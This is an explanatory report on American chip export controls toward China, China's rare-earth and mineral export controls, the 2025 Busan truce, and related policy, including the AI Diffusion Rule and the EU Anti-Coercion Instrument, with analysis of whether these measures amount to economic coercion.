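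In April 2025 the Trump administration barred unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it promised to grant the licences. American negotiators had insisted throughout the spring that the H20 was not up for discussion in their trade talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then acknowledged that it had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). In the same weeks the administration lifted controls on chip-design software in return for more Chinese rare-earth minerals.

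To get the licences, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD also agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The legal basis was doubtful. That September the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed to two possible obstacles: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a federal statute forbids the bureau to charge for considering or issuing a licence. Although the companies had agreed to pay, a payment required for a licence is hard to distinguish from a fee.

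Washington has also bargained by holding controls back. In September 2025 the bureau extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. In November it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year as part of the Busan truce, under which China suspended new limits on rare earths. It then added no companies to the list for more than a year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT were among the candidates it left off, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). At a July 2026 hearing reported by Shepardson and Freifeld, the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks accused the president of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Bessent had earlier used nearly the same words to describe the H20 restrictions as a success.

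### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The H200 is a generation older than the Blackwell chips Nvidia was then selling elsewhere, but it has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure American officials use.

The formal terms followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse such licences, and it now considers each application on its merits if the chip falls below set limits on processing power and memory speed. The limits admit the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. An applicant also has to meet these conditions, among others:

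- Sales to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment, in the United States, to confirm what the chips can do.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places.

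The bureau's authority to do this comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also lets it change the rules without seeking public comment first. The government's share of the money, now 25 per cent, needed a different legal basis, so the day after the bureau announced its rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on advanced chips that are made abroad and pass through the United States. The chips have to pass through because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they are tested in America. Nvidia could avoid the duty by shipping straight from Taiwan to China, but the bureau still refuses licences for such shipments by default, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

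This avoids the most obvious objection to the earlier deal, since the Constitution lets the federal government tax imports. One could still argue that a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is in substance an export tax.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took the unusual step of publishing the bureau's licensing figures in November 2026. According to the figures, the bureau approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Reuters reported the figures, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (2026) gives the approvals for four buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Being on the list does not bar a company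 from buying American chips or show what it uses them for.

In July an American official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China despite export approvals, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Part of the reason was Chinese resistance. Beijing held up the first shipments in January, then let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 chips between them, according to Edwards (2026) in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty*. Chinese regulators had also considered allowing imports only to companies that bought Chinese chips as well. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October.

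Chinese technology companies evidently thought they would do better with the H200, even on these terms, than without it. Their government was much less sure, probably because it also considered the risk of depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips can still rent computing power that runs on them. Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, but when they rent computing power, the chips go to the data centre, which might belong to a Malaysian company. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, therefore controls delivery of the chips to the data centre (law-firm summary in National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

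A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830. On 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast and has the same TPP. The threshold is therefore

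12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

which fits the figure of about 750 that the news site TechCrunch calculated. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, which TPP ignores, so the number is the same for both. It would take about 5,000 H20s to reach the threshold.

The new rule's licensing threshold of 750 chips is low. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which it formally repeals, would have let most buyers order up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. By May, Washington had approved 879,000 chips for China itself, enough for more than a thousand clusters of the size that now needs a licence elsewhere.

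The bureau adds up the capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid the rule. Using a middleman does not avoid it either, because the rule also covers customers who train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The supplier must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre will not provide them, the supplier must resolve the doubt this raises before it ships anything.

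The control also applies to chips already delivered. A data centre must get a licence before it starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, even if its chips have been running for years. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

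A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is. About forty other countries already faced such a requirement. The US government considers the risk of diversion in these five unusually high. When reviewing an application, it will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Recipients with headquarters in the United States need no licence if they report their shipments every month. This exemption doesn't cover the rental control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still cannot rent a thousand H100s to ByteDance without permission.

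The US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the controls and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

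### Megaspeed and chip diversion

A week later the bureau added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six related businesses in South-East Asia to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them American technology now needs a licence, which the bureau will normally refuse. The bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies would pass advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with American export law.

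Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in South-East Asia. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. American criminal investigators are trying to establish how much of that hardware, if any, reached China.

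The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own list of customers to refuse, seventeen months before the government acted. Members of both parties have asked why the government took so long, and Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. The delay shows how much the controls depend on the company whose sales they restrict. Nvidia held the records and could cut off a customer immediately, while the government had to ask for the records and then build a case. This differs from the situation Farrell and Newman described, in which states watch what passes through a hub.

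Lawyers also disagree about how far the listing reaches. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. If he is right, the listing might not cover chips made in Taiwan. A spokesman for the bureau rejects this reading and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

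### Whether the controls work

The argument that the controls slow China down rests mainly on chip counts. In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, estimated that Huawei's manufacturing partner would produce 200,000 of its Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The first figure assumes that output would match an estimate for 2024, and the second includes chips of very different power. But the gap is seventyfold, so even large errors would not close it.

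The licence applications also suggest that domestic chips did not meet companies' needs, since they would probably not otherwise have asked for 3.4 million American chips in six months. They may have asked for more than they wanted, as buyers often do when they expect to get only part of an order, but even the quarter of that number that Washington approved is several times Moolenaar's figure for Huawei's yearly output.

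Chinese output seems to be growing quickly. Huawei planned to ship 600,000 of its newer Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox* (2026). Each 910C combines two of the older processors, so this would be six times the earlier figure. But Introl sells data-centre services, so it isn't a neutral source, and Huawei may ship fewer chips than it planned. The same article cites a warning from think tanks that China's domestic AI computing power could rise by 250 per cent if it bought all the H200s it was allowed. If that is roughly right, the licences would have mattered far more than Huawei's growth in the same year.

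Smuggling and renting both weaken the controls, and both are hard to measure. The value of Megaspeed's purchases does not measure how much it diverted, if anything, and there may be other smuggling routes that nobody has found. As for renting, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and thought that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. His estimate is of electrical capacity, which covers ordinary computing as well as AI. ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to buy more than 1.1 million chips directly for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the bureau refused their requests,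 according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German-language summary of the committee's documents.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models, whether small or large, does not by itself prove whether the controls have worked. Developers can narrow it without extra chips, by using more efficient training methods or by training on the output of American models.

Critics think the controls have led China to do without American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called them a "failure" that helped Huawei become his company's main Chinese competitor. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but others agree. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how Chinese companies stepped up work on their own chips after 2022, and reports that American officials came to think that selling the H200 could slow this work. Nvidia's share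 of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero after the H20 ban, so Washington can no longer threaten to cut off chips that Chinese companies have stopped buying.

When Washington allowed Chinese buyers a much better chip, many tried to come back, as one would expect if the ban was the main reason they had turned to Huawei, but their own government got in the way. Beijing's delays suggest that it wants a domestic chip industry whether or not Americans are willing to sell, in which case lifting the controls would not restore China's earlier dependence on American chips. A defender of Huang's view can answer that Beijing became so determined only because of the 2022 controls. That may well be true, but it is an argument against the original decision to impose them, which can't be undone now.

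Judging by the available figures, the controls appear both to slow China's AI developers now and to speed up the growth of their domestic suppliers. Which effect matters more depends on timing. If the next few years of AI development are decisive, a chip shortage in China during that period is very valuable to the United States, even if Huawei ends up stronger. If progress is slower, the United States may have given up lasting leverage over a large customer in return for a temporary delay.

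Moolenaar proposed a compromise in which Washington would allow sales of chips slightly better than the best that China can make in quantity, and would raise this limit as China improves. American companies could then compete with Huawei for customers without giving China much that it lacked. But the bureau would need accurate, constantly updated information about Chinese factories, and Moolenaar's own figure for Huawei's output was an assumption.

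### Is it economic coercion?

Beijing calls all American chip controls coercion, but the term fits some much better than others. The 2022 controls were not coercive on Nozick's definition or most others, because Washington wanted to limit what China could do, whatever China chose, rather than get it to do anything. Anderson thinks that disabling people can coerce them even if they make no decision in response, and so might disagree about a developer that could not work without the chips.

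The H20 is a better example for Beijing. Whether a licence in return for minerals was an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. It was an offer compared with July 2025, when sales were banned. But Nvidia had been selling the chip freely in March, and by that baseline Washington had carried out a threat and would lift it in return for minerals. A supplier does much the same when it raises its price and then offers a discount. The July baseline is fair only if Washington imposed the ban for security reasons and would otherwise have kept it, which Bessent's remark makes difficult to believe. China was using its minerals in the same way, so it was in no position to complain about the method.

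Chinese developers had few reasonable alternatives, partly because the US government had removed several. Besides refusing to sell American goods, it restricts what factories in Taiwan may make for Chinese designers, and now also what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese customer. On Zimmerman's account, these restrictions make the pressure much easier to call coercive than a refusal to sell would be on its own. The Chinese state had better alternatives than the developers did, since it could wait for Huawei and put pressure on American industry in return.

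Washington's right to make its demands depends on the demand. Few people deny that a government may refuse to arm a military rival, and the November rule has a plausible purpose of that kind, since it stops China from renting chips it may not buy. Beijing replies that Washington has stretched national security to cover ordinary commerce. The licences help Beijing's argument, because a 25 per cent duty wouldn't make a chip safe to sell to China if it were otherwise too dangerous. The bureau could answer that the H200 is a generation old and that its other conditions guard against misuse, but those conditions would work just as well without the duty. The pattern of approvals is also odd. Under the January rule a Chinese company could hope to get H200s in Shanghai, while the bureau still presumed that it would refuse the same company the same chips in Malaysia, where American investigators have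 far better access.

The revenue share is the hardest part to justify, and the party under pressure there was an American company, Nvidia. Nvidia had no right to an export licence, so by Wertheimer's test a refusal would not have wronged it. But Congress had forbidden the bureau to charge for licences, and a government's right to refuse a licence does not entitle it to sell one. Nvidia was still better off paying than losing the sales, so one could also call the deal exploitation.

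Much of the burden falls on people outside both governments. Data-centre operators in the five named countries have to apply for chips that nearby American competitors can import after filing a report, and some will lose Chinese customers whom they were serving lawfully until November. Chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption from another part of the rule unless they already have American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exemption for recommender systems spares some Chinese shoppers, but not people who use Chinese AI models for medicine or teaching.

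The controls have concentrated power in some places and dispersed it in others. Nvidia has lost its near-monopoly in China, and Huawei has a large market with little foreign competition. Outside China, American cloud companies have gained an advantage over local ones. A single office in Washington now decides who may rent even a modest cluster of advanced chips to a Chinese company. Because that office judges each application separately, the administration can favour some companies or ask for something in return for approval.

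### Congress steps in

Congress may soon take away part of that discretion. On 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the three bills in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that AI chips be trackable after export. Nvidia and other companies had argued that such tracking was untested and perhaps impossible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install Nvidia's tracking software.

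The first of these laws would bar a president from offering Blackwell chips in a trade negotiation, whatever Beijing offered in return. American policy on the most powerful chips would again be close to what it was in 2022, when the United States refused to allow their sale to China and would not negotiate over it.

The third bill, the Match Act, covers the machines that make chips and would put most of its pressure on allies. It would further restrict what ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan can sell to China, where ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue this year. American officials would first have to negotiate with the allied governments. If those governments did not agree to matching controls, the administration would impose American controls on the foreign companies.

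## China's controls on rare earths and other minerals

On 2 December 2024, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the United States. China could respond so quickly because it refines most of the minerals that foreign factories need for magnets, batteries and many kinds of chip. Within a year, it was also claiming authority over goods that other countries make with such minerals.

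### From a ban to a worldwide licence

China had required licences for gallium exports to any country since August 2023. The ban on exports to the United States came from the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The notice also barred exports of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. MOFCOM threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed the banned Chinese minerals on to an American buyer.

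In April 2025, days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of the seventeen rare earths, a family of chemically similar metals. The law firm Pillsbury lists the seven as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement applied to exports to every country. Although it was not a ban, it forced some carmakers to cut production or stop it temporarily, according to International Energy Agency findings reported in Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025*.

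The broadest rules followed on 9 October 2025. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require companies outside China to get Beijing's permission to ship certain magnets, magnet parts and coating materials between foreign countries if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the product's value. A German motor worth €1,000 would need a Chinese licence to go to the Netherlands if it contained €1 of Chinese dysprosium. A product made abroad with Chinese rare earths and Chinese refining or magnet-making technology would also need a licence.

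The ministry would normally refuse exports to military users, blacklisted companies and subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. It would decide case by case on exports for making advanced memory chips or logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, and on exports for AI research with potential military uses.

China modelled much of this on American practice. Jones Day (2025), another law firm, identified Chinese versions of three American rules, which cover foreign goods with American content, foreign goods made with American technology, and subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. The content threshold in the first American rule is usually 25 per cent, though lower for some goods and destinations. Washington had announced the third rule only ten days earlier.

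Sellers would also have had to tell each buyer what share of a product's value came from Chinese rare earths, and exporters would have had to file documents with the ministry, so Beijing would have learned a good deal about who depends on its minerals. But China suspended the rules for foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025.

### Why refining matters more than mining

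An AI processor is mostly silicon, and the controlled minerals matter more for the equipment around it and the machines that make it. Gallium compounds handle light, radio signals and high voltages better than silicon does, so manufacturers use them in the lasers that link servers and in some data-centre power supplies. Integrated circuits account for 74 per cent of American gallium consumption, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Germanium goes into the glass of optical fibres, and synthetic diamond cuts and polishes wafers. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets stay strong when hot. These magnets have many uses, including in the motors of chipmaking machines. Yttrium compounds protect the inside of the chambers where plasma etches the chips.

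China's share grows at each step from the mine to the magnet. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the main type of permanent magnet, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2005 it made about half of those magnets. A mine in a friendly country therefore gives little protection if the ore still has to go to China. For example, the American company MP Materials sold rare-earth concentrate from its Californian mine to China until July 2025 (Kumaresan, 2026, *USAR, CRML, UAMY, MP Stocks Drop Premarket*).

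Rare-earth refining is slow to copy partly because neighbouring elements are chemically almost identical. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than the next. If each round doubled the ratio of one metal to its neighbour, going from equal parts to about 1,000 to 1 would take ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A real plant must also recover most of what each round leaves behind and repeat the process for every pair of metals, which can take hundreds of tanks and years of adjustment.

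The business risk is at least as serious. Chinese refineries have steady demand and low costs because they sell to a huge domestic magnet industry. A new refinery elsewhere has neither advantage and can lose its customers as soon as China resumes cheap exports. China also controls exports of refining technology. Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects the United States to rely on Chinese rare earths well into the 2030s, even though it is building mines and plants quickly.

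### The exchange at Busan

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and their governments described the result differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, in effect removing all the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023. The spokesperson for China's commerce ministry promised only to suspend its 9 October measures for a year, and did not mention general licences.

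According to the United States, China also agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, suspend its retaliatory tariffs and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, put off a larger increase and suspended penalties on Chinese shipping.

The United States also suspended the Affiliates Rule, which covered companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The rule affected 20,000 Chinese firms, according to the headline of Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025). The United States suspended it in direct exchange for China's rare-earth suspension, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

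The truce was due to end in November 2026. The two governments had agreed in September to extend it by two months, and China and the United States each issued the necessary notices on 9 November. On 24 November China also extended its suspension of the gallium ban, to 27 January. The main measures stood as follows at the start of December 2026:

| Measure | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium, all destinations | August 2023 | In force |
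| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

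The table fits Beijing's account of Busan much better than Washington's. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, says the latest extension pauses restrictions aimed at the United States but leaves the general licensing system in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China in early November to carry out its Busan promises "fully and immediately". A former American official told The National that some in the government believe China "has overpromised and underdelivered".

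Relations have since become more tense. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and a Chinese spokesman said Beijing reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Did Washington back down?

China's export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down" in the 2025 trade war, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The best evidence is that in the early summer of 2025, before the Busan summit, Washington lifted its controls on chip-design software explicitly in exchange for more rare earths. After the summit, Washington also went more than a year without adding companies to its blacklist.

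The Busan agreement is weaker evidence. The Affiliates Rule was a month old and China's October rules were three weeks old, so suspending them returned both sides roughly to where they had been in mid-September. Trump had also threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, which gave Beijing a strong reason to retreat too. The American controls on the most powerful chips, which China has wanted to end since 2022, remained.

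Other pressures pushed Washington towards a deal. The tariffs raised costs for American importers, financial markets fell sharply in April 2025, soybean farmers had lost their largest foreign customer, and Nvidia was lobbying to sell its chips in China. Outsiders cannot tell how much each pressure mattered, and the officials who know have reason to present any concession as a bargain they wanted.

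The events of November 2026 suggest a limit to Beijing's power. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but eight days after the rule came out, it extended the pause on the gallium ban. China's control over minerals seems to have made Washington withdraw or delay some new restrictions, but it has not ended the main chip controls or prevented this addition to them.

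China suspended its controls instead of repealing them, so it can also ask for concessions each time the suspension is about to end. The United States can do the same with the Affiliates Rule.

### Why the truce holds, and why both sides prepare for its end

Mutual dependence can sustain a truce without trust. Suppose a government would gain 10 at once by breaking the truce, then lose 4 a year to the other side's retaliation until it found new suppliers. If that took five years, it would lose 20, so it would do better to keep the truce. If new refineries were only two years from opening, it would lose 8 and do better to break the truce. The other side can see the refineries being built, and may be tempted to use its leverage before they open.

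Each side therefore has a reason to depend less on the other, even though their mutual dependence helps restrain both. China is building up its own chip industry. The United States has turned to stockpiles, purchasing rules and public money for mines and refineries.

Congress set aside $2 billion for the national defence stockpile in July 2025, and in February 2026 the administration announced Project Vault, a reserve for civilian manufacturers with about $12 billion in planned funding. A reserve can keep factories running through a short cut-off but does not create new suppliers. The Aerospace Industries Association says its members have built stockpiles too, but *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearDefense, argues that these company stockpiles give mineral producers no lasting reason to expand. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon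 may no longer buy Chinese rare-earth magnets, and an executive order of July 2026 ends most waivers. The ban should create steady demand for magnets made elsewhere if the government enforces it.

Some new supply has arrived. USA Rare Earth began large shipments from its Serra Verde operation in Brazil in October 2026, under a long-term contract backed by the American government. The IEA found that refining became more concentrated for most minerals in 2025 but less so for rare earths, which it attributed to new output in the United States and Malaysia. The amounts are still small, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) lists gallium projects announced by companies in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but China still makes 99 per cent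 of the basic metal.

Public funding commitments for critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, yet total investment fell by 9 per cent in 2025. The truce may discourage private investors. Gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in the spring of 2026. That gap should make a European refinery very profitable, but it could close as soon as Beijing relaxes its controls. This risk is why the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials a ten-year minimum price in 2025.

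Japan's experience suggests how long it takes to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. Japan then financed an Australian producer, built up stocks and redesigned products to use less of the minerals. Over about a decade, its dependence on China fell from roughly 90 per cent to 60 per cent. Individual companies move faster, but Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the 2018–19 trade conflict in which affected American firms still took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Having paid for the search, companies often keep the new supplier after tensions ease, so China can permanently lose customers even if it soon suspends a control.

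AI hardware makers may be better protected from these controls than carmakers. They need small quantities and can pay far more, so they could probably outbid others for the limited output of refineries outside China, unless governments reserved it for weapons.

### Europe's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has a law for such disputes, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It defines economic coercion as using or threatening measures on trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The procedure has three main steps:

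1. The European Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The member states decide whether it is coercion, normally within eight to ten weeks. This takes a qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population, so no single government has a veto.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to the measure. If that fails, it can respond with tariffs, limits on exports or investment, or exclusion from public contracts.

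The first two steps could take six months. China announced its October rules 53 days before foreign companies would need licences, so an examination opened that day could still have been under way when the deadline arrived. The Commission can move faster if governments want it to, and the law is meant partly as a deterrent. But the EU had not used it by the end of 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France urged his fellow leaders to consider using it against China in October 2025, and against the United States in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. Trump withdrew that threat before the EU acted.

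The October rules would also probably not have met the definition, because China did not tie them to any particular European policy. A better candidate was China's treatment of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of the company in September 2025, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which carmakers relied on. The White House listed China's promise to let those exports resume among the things Washington obtained at Busan, although the dispute was between China and the Netherlands.

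### Judging the October 2025 rules

Beijing said it wanted to stop foreign companies from passing its rare earths to military users, but the rules that reached ordinary manufacturers abroad look more like a threat intended for bargaining. Beijing announced them ten days after the Affiliates Rule and suspended them when Washington suspended that rule. It traded them away but kept the ban on supplying the American military, which has the clearest security purpose. If Beijing's only purpose was to stop military use, the rules were a restriction with no demand attached, like the American chip controls of 2022. Refusing to comply would have left a Korean motor company and its Dutch customer worse off than in September 2025, when they could trade without Beijing's permission.

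Manufacturers had few reasonable alternatives in the time available. They and their governments were partly responsible, because for decades they had been content to leave a cheap and polluting industry to China. But the notice also covered rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese material and technology, and another measure issued the same day restricted the technology itself. Beijing was therefore withholding its own goods and also making it harder to build alternatives, which counts heavily against it on Zimmerman's account of coercion.

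A government has a stronger right to restrict exports of its own minerals than to control a foreign motor containing a trace of them. Even its right to restrict exports is limited in China's case, because China has accepted trade rules, and the World Trade Organization ruled against its earlier rare-earth quotas in 2014. China can reply that the United States claims similar power over foreign chips. That is a fair response to objections from the US government, but not to objections from companies in countries that wrote neither set of rules.

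Those countries stood to lose the most from the controls and had the least say in them. The IEA estimated that expanded controls could put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of all production that depends on the minerals; actual losses would depend on how many licences Beijing refused. Korean chipmakers expected the rules to cover their main products. According to Geopolitechs, ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying Dutch and American officials. The rules might well not have applied to a finished machine priced at $200 million, which would have needed to contain $200,000 worth of the listed rare earths to reach the threshold, but they might have applied to its replacement motors.

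A company like ASML could have needed permission from the US government to sell to a Chinese customer and from the Chinese government to ship parts to an American one. If both sets of rules took full effect, the two governments would have licensing power over much of the same supply chain, and a Dutch or South Korean manufacturer could lose its business if it satisfied only one of them.

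## Chips and data centres offered to other countries on conditions

Most countries that want advanced AI chips are not rivals of the United States, and they cannot make the chips themselves. The US government can therefore attach conditions to sales, such as guarding the chips against smuggling, limiting ties with Chinese companies or investing in America. The Biden administration tried to set its conditions in a single worldwide rule. The Trump administration dropped that rule and has mostly bargained with governments one at a time, above all with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

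### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers for chip exports. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, faced no limit. Buyers in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. The middle tier covered all other countries, including the Gulf states, Poland and Switzerland.

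A middle-tier country could import computing power equal to 50,000 advanced AI chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Licensing officials would presume approval up to that cap and refuse applications above it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains. A country could get more in two ways:

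- Its government could sign an arrangement with Washington that aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. This doubled the cap to 100,000.
- A company based there could meet American security standards and become a "National Validated End User". It could then buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, which did not count against the national cap.

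A government that signed, and had one approved company, could therefore get up to 420,000 chips. But neither announcement described how a country could join the 18 that faced no limits.

Cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could get a broader approval to build almost anywhere if they kept most of their chips at home or in allied countries. An American company with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any single country outside that group. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models, so a middle-tier country could not have avoided the chip limits by importing a model's files.

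On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, reports that the administration objected to the burden on industry and to diplomatic tension with countries given "second-tier" status. The administration also argued that blanket limits could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The bureau never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

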